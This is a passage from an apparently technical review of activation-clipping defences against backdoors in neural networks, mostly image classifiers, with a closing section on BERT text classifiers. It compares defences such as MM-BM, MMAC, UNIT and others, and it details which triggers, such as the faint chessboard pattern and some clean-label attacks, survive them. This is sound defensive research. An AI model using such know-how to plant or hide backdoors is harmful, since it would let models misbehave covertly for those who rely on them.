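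A defender could also run the detector first and clip only the models it flags. Unattacked classifiers then lost almost no accuracy on average, because most of them were left unclipped, but any backdoors the detector missed stayed active. For the single-colour patch with one source class, the detector missed 2 of 10 models, and the average attack success rate across all ten was 29.5%, compared with 12.2% when every model was clipped.

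### Less conventional attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested MM-BM on attacks designed to avoid some of the usual signs of poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the attacker takes correctly labelled images of the target class, disturbs their ordinary features, and adds the trigger, so that the network relies on the trigger. The strongest version poisoned 25% of the training images. MM-BM reduced its ASR from 94.1% to 1.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.7% to 86.1%.

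An input-aware attack uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every image, each designed not to work on other images. This appears to conflict with an explanation based on repetition, but Wang and colleagues argue that the generated triggers still share features and resemble one another inside the network, even if their pixels differ. The caps mostly worked, reducing the ASR from 99.4% to 12.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 87.2%.

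The third attack, WaNet, warps the image slightly and smoothly. MM-BM reduced its ASR from 96.5% to 8.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.0% to 86.7%. Like the chessboard, WaNet's trigger is hard to see and covers the whole image, so those two properties alone cannot explain why clipping fails against the chessboard. One possible difference is that moving an edge even slightly can change the pixels beside it by far more than 3 out of 255. But the WaNet experiment also used a different architecture and training procedure, so the two results are not a controlled comparison.

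### Why the chessboard survives

To see what the caps were doing, Wang and colleagues optimised them twice for the same model, first on clean images with their correct labels, as a defender would, and then on triggered images labelled as the target class. The second set of caps shows roughly how high each channel's activations must be allowed to go for the backdoor to keep working.

In a model with the BadNets patch, some channels in the first convolutional layer needed much higher caps on triggered images than on clean ones. Caps learned from clean images therefore suppressed activations that the backdoor depended on. In a model with the chessboard trigger, the caps for triggered and clean images were much closer together. Wang and colleagues conclude that the chessboard's activations are only slightly larger than those on clean images.

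They suggest that this follows from the size of the perturbation. Changing each pixel by 3 out of 255 cannot change any early neuron's activation by much, so the network learns to combine moderate changes in relatively many neurons. The caps reduce these changes slightly, but enough remains to produce the target class.

This measurement is indirect because it compares the limits that two optimisations settled on. Wang and colleagues published direct measurements of each channel's peak activation in 2023, and these agree with it. The 2022 comparison also covered only the first layer of one model per trigger, so it does not show whether the small early changes add up to large activations in later layers, which MM-BM did not cap in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The failure is therefore clearer evidence against caps near the input than against clipping in general.

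The detector had far less trouble with the chessboard. For each class, it starts from 30 random images and adjusts their pixels to increase the margin, keeping the largest value it finds. It then takes the class with the largest maximum margin, r, fits a distribution H to the values of the other classes, and computes

p = 1 − H(r)^(K − 1)

where K is the number of classes. This is the probability that the largest of K − 1 values drawn from H would exceed r. If p is below 0.05, the detector reports a backdoor and names that class as the target. The search needs pixels that it can adjust gradually, and Wang and colleagues doubt that it would transfer well to text.

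In a larger test with 30 models per setting, the detector identified the chessboard backdoor and its target class in 26 of 30 CIFAR-10 models with one source class and in 27 of 30 with nine source classes. It raised a false alarm on 4 of 30 clean models. On traffic signs, it found 22 of 30 chessboard backdoors.

Most of these classifiers had a target class with an abnormal maximum margin, although the trigger barely pushed their early neurons past the clean range. Both can be true because a margin adds up contributions from many neurons, so it can be abnormal even if no single neuron is. However, the two measurements are not directly comparable because they use different inputs. The detector searches all possible images for the largest margin, and the image it finds may excite neurons much more strongly than the chessboard does.

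An abnormal margin can also arise without an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that class imbalance can cause similar overfitting, so a class with many more training images than the others may have an unusually large margin. They also describe "intrinsic backdoors", patterns that have this effect in a clean model. In handwritten digits, for instance, one small white stroke can make a clean classifier read most 5s as 6s. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) add in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* that overfitting from class imbalance noticeably reduces accuracy on new images, whereas a successful backdoor leaves it almost unchanged.

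The name "maximum-margin backdoor mitigation" (MM-BM) is slightly misleading, because the loss that the method minimises does not include margins. The loss penalises high caps, which is meant to reduce the margin by lowering activations. Wang and colleagues later called the omission "somewhat surprising", because the original paper had identified the overfitting by its unusually large margins.

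## Caps chosen to limit the classifier's margin, 2023

In 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced maximum-margin activation clipping (MMAC). Unlike MM-BM, MMAC chooses the caps partly by how much they reduce the largest margins the network can produce. There was some reason to expect this to help against the chessboard trigger, because the target class of a chessboard backdoor usually had an abnormal margin, even though the trigger barely pushed early neurons past their clean range. A companion method, the maximum-margin defence framework (MMDF), compares the original and capped networks on each input to decide whether the input contains a trigger.

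### From the size of the caps to the size of the margin

Let g_k(x) be the original logit of class k and ḡ_k(x; Z) its logit under the caps Z. MMAC minimises

Loss = average over clean images x and classes k of [ḡ_k(x; Z) − g_k(x)]² + λ · average over classes k and searches j of M_kj(Z)

where M_kj(Z) is the largest margin that search j finds for class k in the capped network:

M_kj(Z) = max over images x of [ḡ_k(x; Z) − max over i ≠ k of ḡ_i(x; Z)]

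The first term is the same as in MM-BM and penalises changes to the clean logits. The second term replaces MM-BM's penalty on the size of the caps. Each search works like those of the MM-BD detector and may stop at a local peak instead of the highest one. Wang and colleagues run many searches per class (50 on CIFAR-10) for that reason, and to lower large margins wherever they occur. The average covers every class, so the defender doesn't need to know which one is the target.

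The procedure alternates between images and caps:

1. Set every cap to 1 and λ to a small value such as 0.1.
2. Hold the caps fixed and search for the images with the largest margins in the capped network.
3. Hold those images fixed and take gradient steps on the caps to reduce the loss.
4. After each step, adjust λ as in MM-BM to keep accuracy on the clean set at about 95% or higher.
5. After a set number of steps, return to step 2, because the old images may no longer have the largest margins under the new caps.

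Unlike MM-BM, MMAC starts with tight caps, and the first term raises them where the clean logits require it.

Suppose two neurons in the same layer both have a cap of 4 and feed only the target logit, with weights of 3 and 0.1. Lowering either cap by 1 reduces MM-BM's penalty by the same amount. But if an image drives both neurons to their caps, lowering the first cap cuts the target margin by 3, while lowering the second cuts it by only 0.1. MMAC penalises the margin, so it pushes the first cap down much more strongly. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) makes the related criticism that MM-BM's penalty does not adjust for differences in the scale of activations between layers. A penalty on the margin largely avoids this problem because it weighs each cap by its effect on the logits.

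MMAC can lower many caps slightly when their combined effect on the margin is large, but it still limits each neuron separately.

Wang and colleagues argue theoretically that clipping may prevent a small trigger added to the image from changing the classifier's answer. A neuron held at its cap does not respond to a small change in the input, so clipping can weaken the trigger's effect on the target logit, while the first term of the loss keeps the source logit roughly as it was. The argument depends on the relevant neurons being at their caps, so it gives little reason to expect protection against a faint trigger that works through neurons below their caps.

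### Comparing the two networks

MMDF keeps the original network and runs it alongside the capped one. If the original network assigns input x to class c, the test statistic is the drop in that class's margin:

S(x) = [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)] − [ḡ_c(x; Z) − max over k ≠ c of ḡ_k(x; Z)]

The caps should change little on clean inputs, so S should be near zero for those inputs and large for triggered ones. The defender computes S for each input in the clean set and fits a normal distribution to the values. Any new input whose S falls in the top 0.5% of that distribution, which starts about 2.6 standard deviations above the clean mean, is flagged.

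MMDF returns the original network's answer for any input it does not flag. The defender can either reject a flagged input or assign it the class other than c that has the highest logit in the capped network.

In the earlier example with two classes and three neurons, trigger A still fools the capped network when the source image is less typical of its class. The caps lower the target class's logit from 12.5 to 4.5 and leave the source class's at 4. The target's margin falls from 8.5 to 0.5, so S is 8. If S stays close to zero on clean images, MMDF flags the input, rules out the target class and returns the correct answer. Trigger B stays below both caps, so S is zero and MMDF doesn't correct the wrong answer.

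Ruling out the original answer lowers the ASR whatever the capped network computes. If the check flagged 99% of triggered images and the defender then guessed at random among the other nine classes, the ASR would be about 1%, but only 11% of triggered images would receive their true label. MMDF's ASR therefore mostly measures how many triggered inputs the check catches. Poisoned-sample accuracy better tests whether the capped network can still classify them. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* notes that the original MM-BM paper does not report whether triggered images regain their correct label, but the 2023 comparison does.

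### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the three clipping methods with several older defences on six attacks, each with nine source classes. The strongest of the older defences was I-BAU, which searches for a perturbation of each image that causes an error and then retrains the network to resist it. I-BAU had 100 clean images per class, and the clipping methods had 50. Each cell of the table gives the ASR followed by poisoned-sample accuracy, both in per cent.

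| Attack | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 81.8 / 14.2 | 26.2 / 52.1 | 0.5 / 67.4 | 3.2 / 84.6 |
| BadNets patch | 1.5 / 86.5 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 0.1 / 86.0 | 2.5 / 85.5 |
| Blended patch | 3.5 / 86.9 | 4.0 / 85.2 | 1.2 / 86.9 | 6.6 / 82.5 |
| WaNet | 9.9 / 78.2 | 4.2 / 84.2 | 2.7 / 85.0 | 4.6 / 82.0 |
| Input-aware | 1.6 / 79.8 | 1.7 / 81.9 | 3.4 / 80.8 | 1.6 / 80.6 |
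| Clean-label | 1.8 / 85.8 | 1.7 / 85.8 | 0.0 / 86.8 | 35.6 / 57.0 |

The margin penalty helped most against the two triggers that cover the whole image. It cut the average ASR from 81.8% to 26.2% for the chessboard and from 9.9% to 4.2% for WaNet. MM-BM already worked well against the local patches, and MMAC was slightly worse there on both measures.

MMAC's chessboard result also varies widely between models, with a mean of 26.2% and a standard deviation of 36.5 points. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is about 44 points, which would require every model to be at either 0% or 100%. So the caps probably removed the backdoor almost completely from some models and left it largely intact in others. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which kind of model they have.

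On the chessboard attack, MMDF had the lowest ASR of any method, but many triggered images only moved to another wrong class. Compared with MMAC, MMDF moved about 26% of triggered images out of the target class but raised the share with the correct label by only 15 points. I-BAU had a higher ASR, at 3.2%, but repaired the network much better, restoring the true label to 85% of triggered images.

The check can also introduce errors, because when it misses a triggered input, MMDF returns the original network's answer even if the capped network's was correct. This probably explains the input-aware result, where MMDF's ASR was twice MMAC's. In their paper on overfitting, Wang and colleagues describe a version that also flags every input on which the two networks disagree, which should prevent most such errors.

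They suggest that fine-tuning could improve poisoned-sample accuracy on the harder attacks. *PAD-FT* (2024) combined learned caps with fine-tuning. It uses data that the method itself selects as clean, rather than a separate clean set.

### Other attacks and the cost of clipping

The chessboard trigger was even harder to defend against when the attack used a single source class. MMAC left the attack success rate at 58%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and only 30% of triggered images received their true label. MMDF reduced the attack success rate to 4.6% and raised the share of correctly labelled triggered images to 64%.

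The opposite happened in "all-to-all" attacks, in which the trigger moves each image to the class after its own, so that class 3 becomes class 4. MMAC cut the chessboard's ASR from 89.6% to 2.4%, and 85.7% of triggered images received their true label. This is surprising if the chessboard escapes caps only because it is faint, since it was just as faint in this attack. A possible explanation is that the network has to combine the trigger with features of the source class to choose the target, and caps may disrupt that combination more easily than a general push towards one class. MMDF did worse than MMAC here, with an ASR of 10%.

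Wang and colleagues also tested three other image collections, giving the defender only five clean images per class. MMAC reduced the ASR of the BadNets patch to 4.0% or less on all three, but the chessboard's ASR was still 26.6% on CIFAR-100 and 19.1% on German traffic signs. MMDF lowered the traffic-sign figure only to 18.0%, because it rules out the original answer only for inputs that its check flags.

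Clipping also reduces accuracy on models that nobody has attacked. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.4% to 88.7% with MM-BM, 87.5% with MMAC and 89.0% with MMDF. On traffic signs, it fell from 94.9% to about 90% with both newer methods.

MMDF can differ from the original network only on inputs it flags, so to lose 2.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 it must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, nearly five times the 0.5% expected from its 0.005 threshold. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set may not give an accurate curve. When MMDF flags a clean image that the original network classified correctly, it rules out the correct class and so misclassifies the image.

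MMAC is slow because it repeatedly searches for large margins. It took about 274 seconds to process one ResNet-18, compared with 25 seconds for MM-BM. A defender has to run it only once per model, but the number of searches grows with the number of classes.

### Limits in both directions

An upper limit is enough for a ReLU because its output never falls below zero. A leaky ReLU passes on negative values at a reduced size, so its output has no lower bound either. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and leaky ReLUs that multiply negative values by 0.1. In the first convolutional layer, the trigger produced activations of unusually large absolute size, so they learned a lower limit as well as a cap:

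max(min(a, upper limit), lower limit)

MMAC reduced the ASR from 99.98% to 4.8% but also lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 87.2%. Poisoned-sample accuracy was 75.7%, about eight points lower than in the main experiment with ordinary ReLUs. MMDF reduced the ASR to 0.01% and reached a poisoned-sample accuracy of 78.4%.

This result comes from a single network, but it suggests that the premise that triggers cause large activations is too narrow for networks whose activations can be strongly negative. A trigger may push some activations above their clean range and others below it. The downward changes would be harder to see in an ordinary ReLU network.

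### Overfitting without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested whether caps could reduce the overfitting that comes from class imbalance, which makes a classifier favour the common classes.

On a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 times as many images in the most common class as in the rarest, MMAC's own objective lowered clean accuracy from 73.4% to 72.6%. It did not help because it preserves the logits on clean images. Those logits are mostly sound in a backdoored network, but in an imbalanced classifier they contain the bias that needs correcting.

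They therefore replaced the first term with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. The result is maximum-margin overfitting mitigation (MMOM):

Loss = average over clean images (x, y) of cross-entropy(ḡ(x; Z), y) + λ · average over k and j of M_kj(Z)

where y is the true label. With 50 clean images per class, this raised accuracy on the same classifier from 73.4% to 81.0%. The gain came from the rare classes, and the common ones lost a little. A method that corrects for the imbalance during training reached 82.5%, but it needs control of the training and the number of images in each class.

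Caps could not make up for features that the network had never learned. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, half the classes had five training images each, and the classifier had zero accuracy on most of those classes. MMOM lowered overall accuracy from 39.2% to 37.1%, because it could not improve the rare classes and still clipped activations that the common classes needed.

Wang and colleagues also trained the imbalanced CIFAR-10 classifier for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 200. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 75.1%, but accuracy on the two rarest classes fell. MMOM then raised overall accuracy to 82.8%. MMOM barely changed the accuracy of classifiers trained on balanced data, which went from 93.2% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10.

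These results show that caps can help a network that nobody has attacked, but they are weaker evidence that large margins caused the bias. Setting λ to zero, which removes the margin penalty, still gave 80.1% accuracy, and the best value of λ in that test gave only 80.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting the caps to a small, balanced set of labelled images. The penalty did shift some accuracy from the most common class to the rarest, as the overfitting account predicts.

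*Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* reports that clipping also helps ordinary models. Clipping the features inside a network at a fixed threshold made overconfident predictions less confident, which brought confidence closer to accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Large activations can therefore accompany excessive confidence without any backdoor, so a defender cannot infer an attack just because clipping helps.

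### Shifting activations back

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, looked at the whole distribution of a neuron's activations rather than just its upper end. They found that a trigger shifts this distribution because it changes the activations of different images in a similar direction. Their defence tries to reverse the shift.

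The defender first needs an estimate of the trigger. An existing detector searches for a small pattern that sends clean images to one class, and the defender adds this pattern to clean images from the affected source classes. For each neuron, the defence then replaces the activation z with

h(z) = max(min((z − μ)/σ, ω), v)

Here μ shifts the values, σ rescales them, and ω and v are upper and lower limits. The defence adjusts these four numbers until the histogram of triggered activations matches the clean histogram as closely as possible. At test time, it returns the original network's prediction unless that is the suspected target class, in which case it returns the corrected network's prediction.

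Clipping is part of this formula, but the main experiments did not rely on it. The networks already had batch normalisation layers, and Li and colleagues adjusted only the means and standard deviations stored in them. The title of the journal version, *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (2025), reflects this. Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-class network with bell-shaped data, that accuracy on triggered inputs rises steadily as the shift and rescaling bring the two distributions together.

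This defence worked well against the chessboard. At the strength used in the clipping experiments, 3 out of 255, the ASR was 4.0% and 87.8% of triggered images received their true label, compared with 67% for MMDF. The comparison favours this defence, which used an estimate of the trigger and twice as many clean images. Still, the result shows that a defender can undo most of the chessboard's effect without changing the trained weights, by shifting whole distributions of activations rather than capping their largest values.

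To see whether the shift comes from the backdoor or from the pattern itself, Li and colleagues ran images with the same triggers through clean and backdoored networks. They compared last-hidden-layer activations on images with and without the trigger using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The BadNets patch gave a divergence of 0.002 in the clean network and 0.32 in the backdoored one. The chessboard trigger, at a strength of 2 out of 255, gave 0.001 and 0.75 respectively.

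The network therefore learns the strong response from poisoned data. The response may not be unique to backdoors, because a network might respond just as strongly to an ordinary feature it has learned, such as a deer's antlers. The chessboard barely raised the peaks in the first layer but shifted the last hidden layer more than the patch did, so small early changes can evidently add up to a large shift later. The divergence does not show whether the shifted activations exceed their clean maximum, so a cap in the last layer might still miss them.

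The correction was less successful against two other patterns that cover the whole image. With a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into each image, the ASR fell to 12.8% and the network classified 62.5% of triggered images correctly. With a pattern of faint sinusoidal stripes, the ASR fell to 1.6%, but the network classified only 33.6% of triggered images correctly.

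## A separate tight cap for each neuron, 2024

Cheng and colleagues presented UNIT at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. Like MM-BM, it looks for the lowest caps that keep clean accuracy acceptable. It does not use margins. Unlike MM-BM, it caps every layer and can set a separate cap for each position in a channel, instead of one for the whole channel.

### Neurons that serve both purposes

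Cheng and colleagues designed UNIT to address a problem with pruning. They divide the neurons of a backdoored network into benign neurons, backdoor neurons and hybrid neurons, which respond to ordinary features and also help the trigger work. Removing a hybrid neuron lowers clean accuracy, but keeping it leaves part of the backdoor in place. A cap can instead cut activations that exceed the neuron's clean range and leave clean values unchanged, though this only helps if the backdoor depends on those higher activations.

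Two of their experiments bear on whether hybrid neurons exist. In the first, they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with Reflection, the trigger that imitates a reflection in glass, and then pruned the network with an existing method. Clean accuracy and the ASR fell together as they pruned more neurons, so pruning never removed the backdoor while leaving accuracy intact. Hybrid neurons would explain this, but so would a pruning method that ranks neurons badly.

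In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared clipping with "rejection", which sets any activation that exceeds its limit to zero. Across six attacks, the average ASR was 5.6% with clipping and 15.2% with rejection. Clipping also gave slightly higher clean accuracy. (The paper's own table gives 3.2% for clipping, but that average covers all 14 attacks in the main comparison.) This suggests that the large values did not serve only the backdoor, since zeroing them should then have worked at least as well as trimming them.

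### One rule for all neurons

A defender could set caps without any optimisation, by measuring each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation s on clean images and using the same multiple z everywhere:

c = μ + z·s

Cheng and colleagues tested these caps on DFST, an attack that uses a generative network to make the whole picture look sunlit. The attack's training procedure also discourages the backdoored network from relying on simple features of the trigger, such as a particular colour. Without caps, the attack success rate was 99.8%.

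| Caps | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| z = 3.5 for every neuron | about 90% | about 20% |
| z = 1.5 for every neuron | about 40% | about 4% |
| UNIT | 91.6% | 4.0% |

The single rule fails because neurons differ in how much the ordinary task depends on their high values. A multiple low enough to stop the backdoor also clips high values that the ordinary task depends on.

The first row supports the large-activation premise more strongly than the paper suggests. Caps at 3.5 standard deviations lowered accuracy by only two or three points but stopped about four-fifths of the attacks. Much of the activation that DFST relies on must therefore be near or above the top of the clean range.

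The paper assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution and equates three standard deviations above the mean with the 98th percentile. In a Gaussian, that point is at about the 99.9th percentile, and the 98th is only about two standard deviations above the mean. The 98% figure would be right for an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail and may well be a closer match for activations after a ReLU.

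### How UNIT tightens its caps

UNIT replaces the single multiple with a search. With 2,500 clean images, it goes as follows:

1. Use 2,000 images for fitting and hold back 500 for validation.
2. Set each cap to its neuron's mean plus four standard deviations, and set a weight α to 0.001.
3. Take one gradient step on the caps to reduce the loss below.
4. Measure accuracy on the validation images. If it is more than two points below the original network's, halve α. Otherwise, double it.
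5. Record the caps if accuracy is within the two points and the sum of the caps is the lowest so far.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, 50 times in all, and use the recorded caps.

The loss is

Loss = average over clean images (x, y) of cross-entropy(ḡ(x; Z), y) + α · (sum of all caps)

MMOM uses the first term, which fits the caps to the true labels, whereas MM-BM fits them to the original logits.

The second term pushes every cap down with the same force, α. The first term pushes back by the amount that classification would suffer if the cap went lower. A cap above all the clean activations meets no resistance, and one that trims values the classifier hardly uses meets little. Each cap therefore falls until

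−∂(cross-entropy)/∂c = α

or until the steps run out. Nothing in the loss refers to triggers. UNIT doesn't try to find the backdoor neurons; it squeezes all of them and relies on the backdoor giving way before the ordinary task does.

The search may contribute less than this description suggests. UNIT takes its gradient steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that typically changes each number by no more than about the learning rate per step. At UNIT's rate of 0.001, ten steps could lower a cap by only about 0.01. In one test on a blended trigger, the ASR fell from 100% to 5.5% after ten steps and to 4.9% after 50. Unless that network's activations were very small, most of that drop probably came from the starting caps. The search evidently mattered more against DFST, since caps at 3.5 standard deviations left an ASR of 20% and the looser starting caps are very unlikely to have left less. The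 code that Cheng and colleagues released runs 300 steps by default and allows a loss of three points, so running it unchanged does not repeat the paper's procedure.

### Results on fourteen attacks

The main comparison used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. Every defence had 5% of the clean training data. UNIT left an average ASR of 3.2% over 14 attacks. The next best was SEAM, with 8.1%. It retrains the network on random labels to make it forget, then on the correct ones. Fine-pruning left 20.2%.

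UNIT had the lowest ASR on ten of the 14 attacks. The table compares it with the best of the seven other defences on each attack. Of these defences, ANP prunes the neurons that react most to small changes in their weights, and Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

| Attack | ASR before (%) | UNIT (%) | Best other defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 (Neural Cleanse) |
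| WaNet | 99.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 (ANP) |
| Instagram filter | 99.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 (ANP) |
| DFST | 99.8 | 4.0 | 6.2 (I-BAU) |
| Reflection | 99.3 | 6.6 | 21.4 (SEAM) |
| Adap-Blend | 82.8 | 15.0 | 18.3 (Neural Cleanse) |

UNIT is more consistent than the other defences, each of which fails badly against at least one attack. Neural Cleanse, for example, left the Reflection backdoor with a 93% success rate. Cheng and colleagues attribute UNIT's weaker result on WaNet to the attack's trigger, which varies from image to image and resembles natural features, making triggered activations harder to tell from clean ones.

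Adap-Blend, the hardest of the 14 attacks, trains the network to represent triggered and clean images similarly. UNIT's result against it depended heavily on the amount of clean data. The ASR was 48% with 500 clean images and 59% with 50. The average over all 14 attacks rose much less, to 5.9% with 500 images and 8.4% with 50, though clean accuracy dropped to 89.4% and 87.6% respectively. With 50 images, the usual split leaves ten for validation, so a two-point tolerance permits no extra mistakes.

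The amount of poisoned data mattered less. When only 50 training images carried a BadNets patch, UNIT still cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.4%, whereas fine-pruning left it at 99.8%.

Two newer clean-label attacks did much better against UNIT. Cheng and colleagues report that the ASR fell only from 95.5% to 38.0% for NARCISSUS and from 88.7% to 48.6% for COMBAT. They suggest these attacks shift activations too slightly for the caps to catch. UNIT brought the ASR of two older clean-label attacks below 2%, so correct labels alone can't be the reason. None of the five recent defences they tested alongside UNIT got NARCISSUS below 41% or COMBAT below 50%.

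Cheng and colleagues also tried capping only some layers, and the results may help explain why earlier clipping methods failed. Capping the first two layers cut the BadNets patch's success rate to 3.2%, but Reflection, the Instagram filter, DFST and Adap-Blend all stayed between 75% and 79%. Capping the last two layers reduced Reflection to 8% but left DFST at 35% and Adap-Blend at 58%. DFST fell below 5% only when every layer was capped. This adds to the suspicion that MM-BM failed against the chessboard partly because of which layers it capped. The chessboard was not among the 14 attacks used to test UNIT, so the paper can't confirm this.

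Cheng and colleagues report the ASR and clean accuracy but not poisoned-sample accuracy, so it is unknown how many triggered images get their true label back. Their stated aim is only that a triggered image should not receive the target label. They also give a single figure per attack, without showing how much results vary between models. The ASR for the blended trigger was 1.2% in the main comparison but 4.9% in the test of step counts, which used a different backdoored model.

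Independent reruns would help with both, but UNIT's figures still appear to come only from the people who designed it. Abad and colleagues surveyed nine conferences, which did not include the one where UNIT was published. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with eight others, but not with UNIT. Its results show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. On DFST, fine-pruning left an ASR of 100% and neural attention distillation left 92%, whereas both left about 14% in UNIT's comparison, which used the same architecture and dataset. Yang and colleagues gave each defence far fewer clean images, and they planted the backdoor in a network that had already finished its ordinary training. Their own method, which widens the gap between the target logit and the others on clean images and then prunes the last layer, left 0.7%.

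### Accuracy lost without an attack

Cheng and colleagues ran UNIT on six networks that nobody had attacked. The drop in accuracy ranged from 0.3 points for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers to 2.8 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The second figure exceeds the two points that UNIT is supposed to allow, as does the loss on 11 of the 14 attacked networks. Two points is ten of the 500 validation images. UNIT keeps the tightest caps that stay within this limit, so it tends to select caps that happen to suit those images, and some of the loss appears only on the test set.

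The ResNet-18 with the BadNets patch lost 2.3 points, slightly less than the unattacked one. Most of the loss under UNIT therefore seems to come from clipping a network at all, whether or not it contains a backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue in *TARE* that researchers should always make this comparison. They train a twin of the attacked model with the same recipe and random seed but essentially no poison, apply the same defence to both, and record what the twin loses. They tested eight defences this way on BadNets backdoors, again not including UNIT. The twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points under seven of them, and the eighth ruined it. I-BAU caused the largest loss of the seven, and the twin lost more under it than the attacked model did.

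A defender can trade some of UNIT's protection for accuracy. On a network with the trojaning attack of 2018, cutting the tolerance from 2 points to 0.01 reduced the accuracy loss from 2.35 points to 0.65, while the ASR rose only from 2.2% to 4.0%. The trigger in that attack is designed to produce very large activations, so this is about the most favourable case for a loose cap.

### The activation plots

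UNIT supports the large-activation premise mainly with plots covering 11 attacks. Clean and triggered images separate in the backdoored networks, even with Adap-Blend, but not in a clean network.

The plots cover only 1% of the neurons in one layer, the 12th. Cheng and colleagues chose these neurons with Shap, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output, and they ran it on triggered images. In a backdoored network, the output on a triggered image is the target class. The neurons that contribute most to that output tend to be ones whose activations the trigger changes, so this selection would probably produce a separation between clean and triggered images anyway. The plots show that such neurons exist, but not how many there are, whether the backdoor would work without them, or how the other 99% behave.

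The clean network is a weaker control than it looks. The trigger does nothing there, so Shap picks neurons that support ten different correct answers rather than one class. A harder test would pick the neurons in a clean network that matter most for recognising deer, then compare their responses to deer and to other animals. The two groups would probably separate too, even without a backdoor.

The results of clipping are better evidence, because they don't depend on someone using the trigger to choose the neurons. But UNIT, like MM-BM, can clip activations within the range that clean inputs produce, so these results don't settle the question either.

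### Bounded activations and a vision transformer

The sigmoid function already limits a neuron's activation to between 0 and 1, and tanh limits it to between −1 and 1. Cheng and colleagues trained networks of both kinds with a BadNets backdoor. UNIT reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to 5.3% and 6.0%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points in each. A cap can therefore stop a backdoor even if its activations aren't enormous, as long as they are high compared with the same neuron's usual values.

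With leaky ReLUs, UNIT reduced the attack success rate to 1.0% using only upper limits. MMAC, which also used lower limits, reduced it to 4.8%, though it had fewer clean images. A lower limit was evidently not essential against this trigger.

*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea to spiking neural networks, whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The defence keeps the values entering a neuron between a floor and a ceiling, which the defender sets using a small set of clean data.

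Cheng and colleagues designed UNIT for convolutional networks but also tried it on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention layers to pass information between them. They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 with BadNets triggers and capped the output of each attention layer. The ASR fell from 100% to 5.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points from 98.4%. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and the easiest of the 14 triggers. On convolutional networks, caps on just the first two layers could stop that trigger.

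### Clipping with the poisoned training data

UNIT needs images that the defender knows to be clean. *PAD-FT*, by Yukai Xu, Yujie Gu and Kouichi Sakurai, drops that requirement but assumes that the defender has the poisoned training set. It gives each training image a score,

score = ½ · cross-entropy(prediction, label) + ½ · cross-entropy(label, prediction)

which is low when the network confidently agrees with the label. It keeps the lowest-scoring images in each class, 2,500 in all, and treats them as clean. It then learns caps with MM-BM's objective and fine-tunes only the last layer.

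The risk is that a network with a working backdoor also assigns high confidence to the labels of poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, about half of the images labelled as the target class carry the trigger, and caps fitted to those images would allow the activations it causes. The researchers suspect that larger selections include more poisoned images.

The selected images worked about as well as a separate clean set. Over six CIFAR-10 experiments with BadNets, blended and WaNet triggers, clipping on the selected images left an average ASR of 18.7%, almost the same as MM-BM with clean data. Fine-tuning the last layer then reduced it to 8.1%. Clean accuracy was about eight points below the original networks' throughout. On CIFAR-100, clipping alone left an ASR of less than 1%, and fine-tuning mostly reduced accuracy, by more than 12 points in the worst case.

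These experiments also tested MM-BM independently. Against the BadNets patch at 10% poisoning, it left an ASR of 28%, compared with the 2% to 3% its designers had reported, though the architecture and settings differed.

*Efficient Activation Clipping for Backdoor Defense in Image Classification* (2024), a short paper by the same three researchers, Xu, Gu and Sakurai, marked as work in progress, returns to a single rule for all neurons. It sets each cap at the neuron's mean plus λ standard deviations. The abstract describes clipping activations during training, using only the training data, but the body describes a post-training method whose appeal is that it needs neither extra data nor optimisation.

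With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method reduced the ASR to 1.1% for the BadNets patch and 9.8% for both a blended trigger and WaNet. MM-BM reduced it to 1.1%, 11.7% and 10.1%, with slightly lower clean accuracy in all three cases. The paper doesn't give the value of λ, which makes the result hard to check. If the result is correct, a single rule can match learned caps against ordinary triggers, and the case for tuning each neuron separately rests mainly on attacks such as DFST.

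## Lower and upper limits for text classifiers, 2024

MM-BM, MMAC and UNIT were all designed for image classifiers. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted MM-BM to text classifiers built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The defence gives each neuron a lower limit as well as an upper one, and it clips activations only on inputs that a detector has flagged. With the lower limit, a triggered activation no longer has to be large, as long as it falls outside the range the neuron covers on clean text.

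### What changes with text

A search can't change a word in small steps the way it can change a pixel's brightness. BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise a logit, but the changed list usually doesn't match any token in the vocabulary.

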